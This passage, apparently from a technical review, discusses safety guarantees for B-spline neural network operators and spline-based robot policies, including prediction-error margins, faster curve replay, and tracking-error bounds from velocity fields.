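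A related problem arises for deep B-spline networks, which predict how a system will behave rather than choose its actions. In *Building Hybrid B-Spline And Neural Network Operators* (2024), a network maps the initial conditions of a set of differential equations to the control points of an approximate solution. The hull property then allows a safety check on finitely many points, but the check is sound for the real system only if the safety margin includes the prediction error. *Stability Analysis of a B-Spline Deep Neural Operator for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) separates that error into the part due to the spline and the part due to the network. Both must vanish for the control points to converge to the true trajectory.

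Other results concern what such networks can represent. *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that for any tolerance, some network predicts the probability of staying safe to within that tolerance. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular trained network is that accurate. Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Deep B-Spline Networks*, prove a similar theorem for families of partial differential equations. They also set some control points from the initial conditions and fixed boundary values, so the spline's starting and boundary values don't depend on training. Accuracy elsewhere does depend on training, though they derive error bounds for two classes of equation.

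### Speed and tracking

All three approaches certify only the planned curve, so guarantees about the robot's motion also require a bound on tracking error. Spline policies can increase that error because they make it easy to replay a curve faster. Han and colleagues execute a predicted curve a(t) as a(nt), which multiplies every speed by n and every acceleration by n². On the table-clearing task with n = 4, their regression-based policy took 11.8 s and succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 23.6 s and 13 runs for the baseline. At the same speed-up on cup stacking, which requires 16 times the acceleration, the policy failed in all 20 runs because the arms could not track the commands.

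Replaying a curve faster doesn't change its path, so the plan still avoids fixed obstacles. However, the new timing can violate a temporal formula. At four times the speed, the robot meets its deadlines sooner, but a required 5 s stay lasts only 1.25 s. The formula therefore has to be checked after the change of speed.

Tian and colleagues partly address tracking error by turning the predicted curve into a velocity field that pulls the robot towards the nearest point on the curve while moving it forward. Under their assumptions, which include a unique nearest point, the robot's distance to the curve never increases. In a test with disturbances, the average error at the end of the motion was 1.1 mm, compared with 26.7 mm for a diffusion policy without this correction.

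If the robot starts within 5 cm of the curve, follows the velocity field exactly and meets no further disturbance, it stays within 5 cm of the curve. A 5 cm margin around fixed obstacles is then enough to avoid collisions until the policy predicts a new curve. The margin doesn't guarantee that the robot meets a deadline, because the field doesn't control when the robot reaches each point. A bound for timed requirements must compare the robot with the plan at the same instant, as the contraction proof does.
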